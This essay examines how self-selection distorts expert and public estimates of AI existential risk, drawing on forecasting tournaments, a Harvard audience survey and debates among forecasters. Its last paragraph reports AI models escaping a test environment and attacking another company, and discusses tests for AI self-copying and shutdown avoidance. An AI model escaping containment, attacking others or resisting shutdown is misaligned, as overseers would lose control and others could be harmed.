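Critics who doubt that AGI is near may have typical views on how dangerous it would be. Suppose the 10% comes from a 50% chance that AGI arrives this century and a 20% chance that it then leads to catastrophe. A professor who accepts the 20% but thinks AGI has only a 5% chance of arriving this century will put the overall risk at 1%. That low figure is evidence about timing, not about whether AGI would be safe.

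*Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* is a first-person account of what attracts people to the subject. Its author, whose fields are mathematics and computer science, already had the prospect of wealth, fun, respect and power, and lacked only "cosmic significance", which a threat to all humanity would provide. The desire for significance could also lead someone to join a frontier lab, so it explains interest in AGI better than it explains worry about it.

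### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. On the curve fitted earlier to the 2023 survey of AI researchers, about 89% of the researchers' answers fall below 50%. Part of the difference comes from the audience survey's question, which told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded.

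Before the talk, people who had read or heard a great deal about the danger gave much the same estimates as people who had heard little. If the arguments had made this audience worried, the people who knew the arguments best should have been the most worried. More likely, people came because they were already uneasy, although a sample of 89 could miss a modest difference.

Before the talk, 93% of the audience also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because few of the audience were undergraduates and AI had advanced in the meantime.

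### Specialists and general forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared 89 experts on various global risks with 80 superforecasters, two groups who had come to the subject in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. Hadshar reports the median forecasts about AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
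|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about 8 times for 2100, so part of the disagreement must have been about timing. In a later survey, participants estimated the risk assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was then six times the superforecasters', down from nine, so most of the disagreement remained even when both groups assumed AGI would arrive.

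The experts were far from a random sample. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it, about 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, since it is unusual for a busy specialist to agree to spend months arguing with strangers about existential risks. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so their estimates seem to reflect a general attitude to danger more than knowledge of AI.

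Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title on questions that resolved within about two years, when it is usually safe to bet that not much will change. The habit of betting that way may make their forecasts less accurate for a technology that changes quickly.

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared, and newer forecasts suggest that the superforecasters had underrated AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. Participants have twice forecast how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, over nine months, the average expected score rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to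 7.89 among superforecasters, halving the gap. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters expected it in 2047 and the experts in 2050.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's next survey, in which the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, superforecasters gave 70% and experts 62%. Superforecasters are therefore no longer more sceptical than experts about AI's importance, timing or smaller harms, though they may still be more sceptical about extinction.

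### Whether the arguments are filtered too

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who himself put the chance of doom at around 10%, argued in about 2023 that selection affects which arguments get made. A small group of clever people had spent years building the case that AGI is dangerous, and no comparable group had built the opposing case. People who find the danger absurd seldom make a career of refuting it, so nobody develops the best version of their objection. A newcomer who compares the two sides will find that the worried side has an answer to everything. Members of Sempere's forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders outnumber full-time critics. Sempere also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to become more worried, and suspected social pressure.

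Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares runs, agreed that such filters exist but thought they were minor. He argued that people would also produce many arguments for danger if the danger were real. Machine learning is a much larger field than AI safety, and its members have social and financial reasons to argue that their work is harmless, so he guessed that the arguments overall leaned towards reassurance. His own institute began by aiming to reach AGI as quickly as possible. It became worried after examining its assumptions, and later lost its first big donor, Peter Thiel, who found it too gloomy. Bensinger added that extra effort on one side matters less as a debate gets older, because people have already found most of the good arguments.

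They may both be right about different stages of a debate. Suppose each side has 20 good arguments to discover, and each full-time researcher finds 5% of the remaining ones a year. Ten people search on the worried side and one on the other. After a year, the worried side has found 8 arguments and the other side 1. After thirty years, the totals are 20 and about 16, and a patient reader could find nearly all the good arguments on both sides. But Sempere pointed out that much of the original case assumed designs unlike today's AI systems. If new technology makes old arguments obsolete, both sides have to start searching again, and the side with more people regains its lead.

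Swoboda and colleagues (2025) give Sempere some support in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, where they write that scepticism about existential risk from AI has received plenty of media coverage but little rigorous treatment. They report that critics such as Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell object that the subject distracts from present problems. This objection is about priorities, so it could be correct even if the risk were 20%.

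The Harvard survey suggests that newcomers are the most easily swayed by whichever case they hear. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the danger, nine raised their estimates after the event and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The experts may already have known the counterarguments, or may have been harder to persuade.

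### What a builder's word is worth

Self-selection makes a builder's opinion weaker evidence, but it does not refute the builder's reasons. For example, an engineer may say that a model is safe because it cannot send anything over the internet without a person's approval. Other people can test whether the approval system works, and the result won't depend on why the engineer took the job. The discount applies to the part of the engineer's confidence that others cannot check.

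The right discount depends on how strongly people's beliefs affect whether they build. Suppose builders typically put the risk at 2%, and they are the tenth of informed people most inclined to build. If optimism correlates with that inclination at only 0.2, as in the nanomaterials example, and estimates scatter as in the log-odds example, the corrected figure is 2.8%. With the much wider scatter in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the same correlation gives 4.5%. If optimism alone decided who builds, the corrected figure would be 10.6% even with the narrower scatter. An outsider who knows only that builders chose their work can't tell which correction is right.

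Alarm and reassurance also deserve different discounts. Suppose an outsider puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and then hears one person's opinion. The table uses invented figures for how often three kinds of speaker would sound alarmed in a world heading for catastrophe and in a world that isn't.

| Speaker | Alarmed if catastrophe is coming | Alarmed if it isn't | Outsider's estimate after alarm | After reassurance |
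|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder at an ordinary lab | 30% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Career AI-risk researcher | 90% | 70% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Builder at a lab that recruits worried people | 75% | 60% | 12.2% | 6.5% |

The ordinary builder is three times as likely to express alarm if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, so hearing that alarm greatly raises the outsider's estimate of the risk. Reassurance from the same person barely changes the estimate, because the outsider expected it anyway. From the career researcher, however, an announcement that the danger had been exaggerated would be much more informative than another warning.

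Some lab employees are not typical builders. Evan Hubinger's job, leading alignment research, attracts people who fear misaligned AI. Jacob Coxon trained models, a job that doesn't select for worry, and gave up Anthropic shares when he resigned. An outsider should therefore give Coxon's alarm more weight than Hubinger's, even though Hubinger may know more about alignment. A chief executive's alarm deserves even less weight if it helps sell the product or shape regulation in the company's favour.

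It is uncertain even whether to adjust Dario Amodei's 25% estimate up or down. Someone might raise it because people who build AI tend to be optimists, or lower it because Anthropic's founders were selected for worry about AI. To choose, an outsider would need to know which selection was stronger.

The weight of a warning also depends on how an outsider comes to hear it. At the table's rate for ordinary builders, a lab with 5,000 employees would have 500 alarmed people even if no catastrophe were coming, so a journalist who looks for one will find one. Finding one alarmed employee is therefore almost no evidence of danger, while a random sample in which 30% were alarmed would be strong evidence. Ten warnings also count for less than ten times as much as one if the employees have all been reading each other's posts.

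The same rule applies to the institute Bensinger described. If it really was founded to hasten AGI, its early change of mind deserves some weight, because it went against the views that had drawn people there. Agreement from people who joined after it became famous for pessimism is weaker evidence.

### Averages, earlier opinions and track records

One way to correct for selection is to average the estimates of groups that lean in opposite directions. In the example, the evidence supports an estimate of 10%, but the plain average of the builders' 1.9% and the 39% from people who warn is about 20%. Averaging the log-odds gives 10%. This method gives the right answer only if both groups are equally strongly selected. If builders are the more optimistic half and the people who warn are the most worried tenth, the log-odds average is 15%.

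Including the judgment of people who neither build AI nor warn about it for a living reduces the dependence on any one group. In a survey of national security practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 40% saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people or more. Most of the practitioners fit that description, though interest in AI policy probably influenced who answered.

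But averaging estimates can't add knowledge that the forecasters lack. One reader of the tournament's results pointed out that when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. The effect of the wording is probably smaller among people who have thought about the question, but averaging would not remove it.

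Asking people for their estimates before they choose a career deals with selection more directly. An outsider could then average the estimates of everyone who might have become a builder, including those who went elsewhere. But students know less than practitioners, and their estimates soon go out of date. A student's estimate from 2022, for example, could not reflect what later models did. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could supply more recent estimates, because it surveys the same people repeatedly and some of them may later move to frontier labs.

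The tournament has produced track records, which can be used to assess people's judgment without considering their motives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. Subject experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI, but superforecasters did so by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Experts did worse on climate technology. They had expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters had expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

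In both AI and carbon capture, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did. That made them more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate about carbon capture, which did not. We would expect this pattern if people choose a field partly because they think it is about to succeed, so the specialists' success in predicting AI doesn't prove that their judgment is unaffected by selection.

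Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so we can't tell from the results whether the worried or the unworried are more reliable about catastrophe. The tournament also scored people on how well they predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together. The median of everybody's forecasts was substantially more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a point in favour of averaging.

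Insiders may also know more than outsiders, in which case an outsider who corrects only for selection will discount their judgment too much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first, but by the second year machine-learning researchers had improved while superforecasters still underestimated it. Lab staff also have the advantage of working with unreleased models. Their knowledge deserves the most weight on what AI can do, because events have tested it there, and less on whether people can control something nobody has built. Inside knowledge is not always reassuring, as the employees who spoke to Mills showed.

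### Judging the arguments directly

An outsider could judge the arguments regardless of who makes them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested how well this works for people willing to put in the effort. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

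The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from governments and the public, not to anything the sceptics had said. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not what kept them apart. The worried group started from the example of large animals that died out after a more intelligent species arrived, while the sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

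Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people because they disagreed, so these results exaggerate how divided informed people are. The groups were almost equally confident that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (88% and 90%). Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and a collapse in human wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30%. They disagreed more about timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

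An outsider who cannot settle those questions can still watch for the evidence each side said would matter. One of the best questions the groups found was whether independent testers would report, by 2030, that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory had, and a clear negative result would reassure the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would probably close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. OpenAI's models have since escaped a test environment and attacked another company. This is closer to a real demonstration than anything available in 2023, but it did not show that the models could survive an attempt to shut them down.
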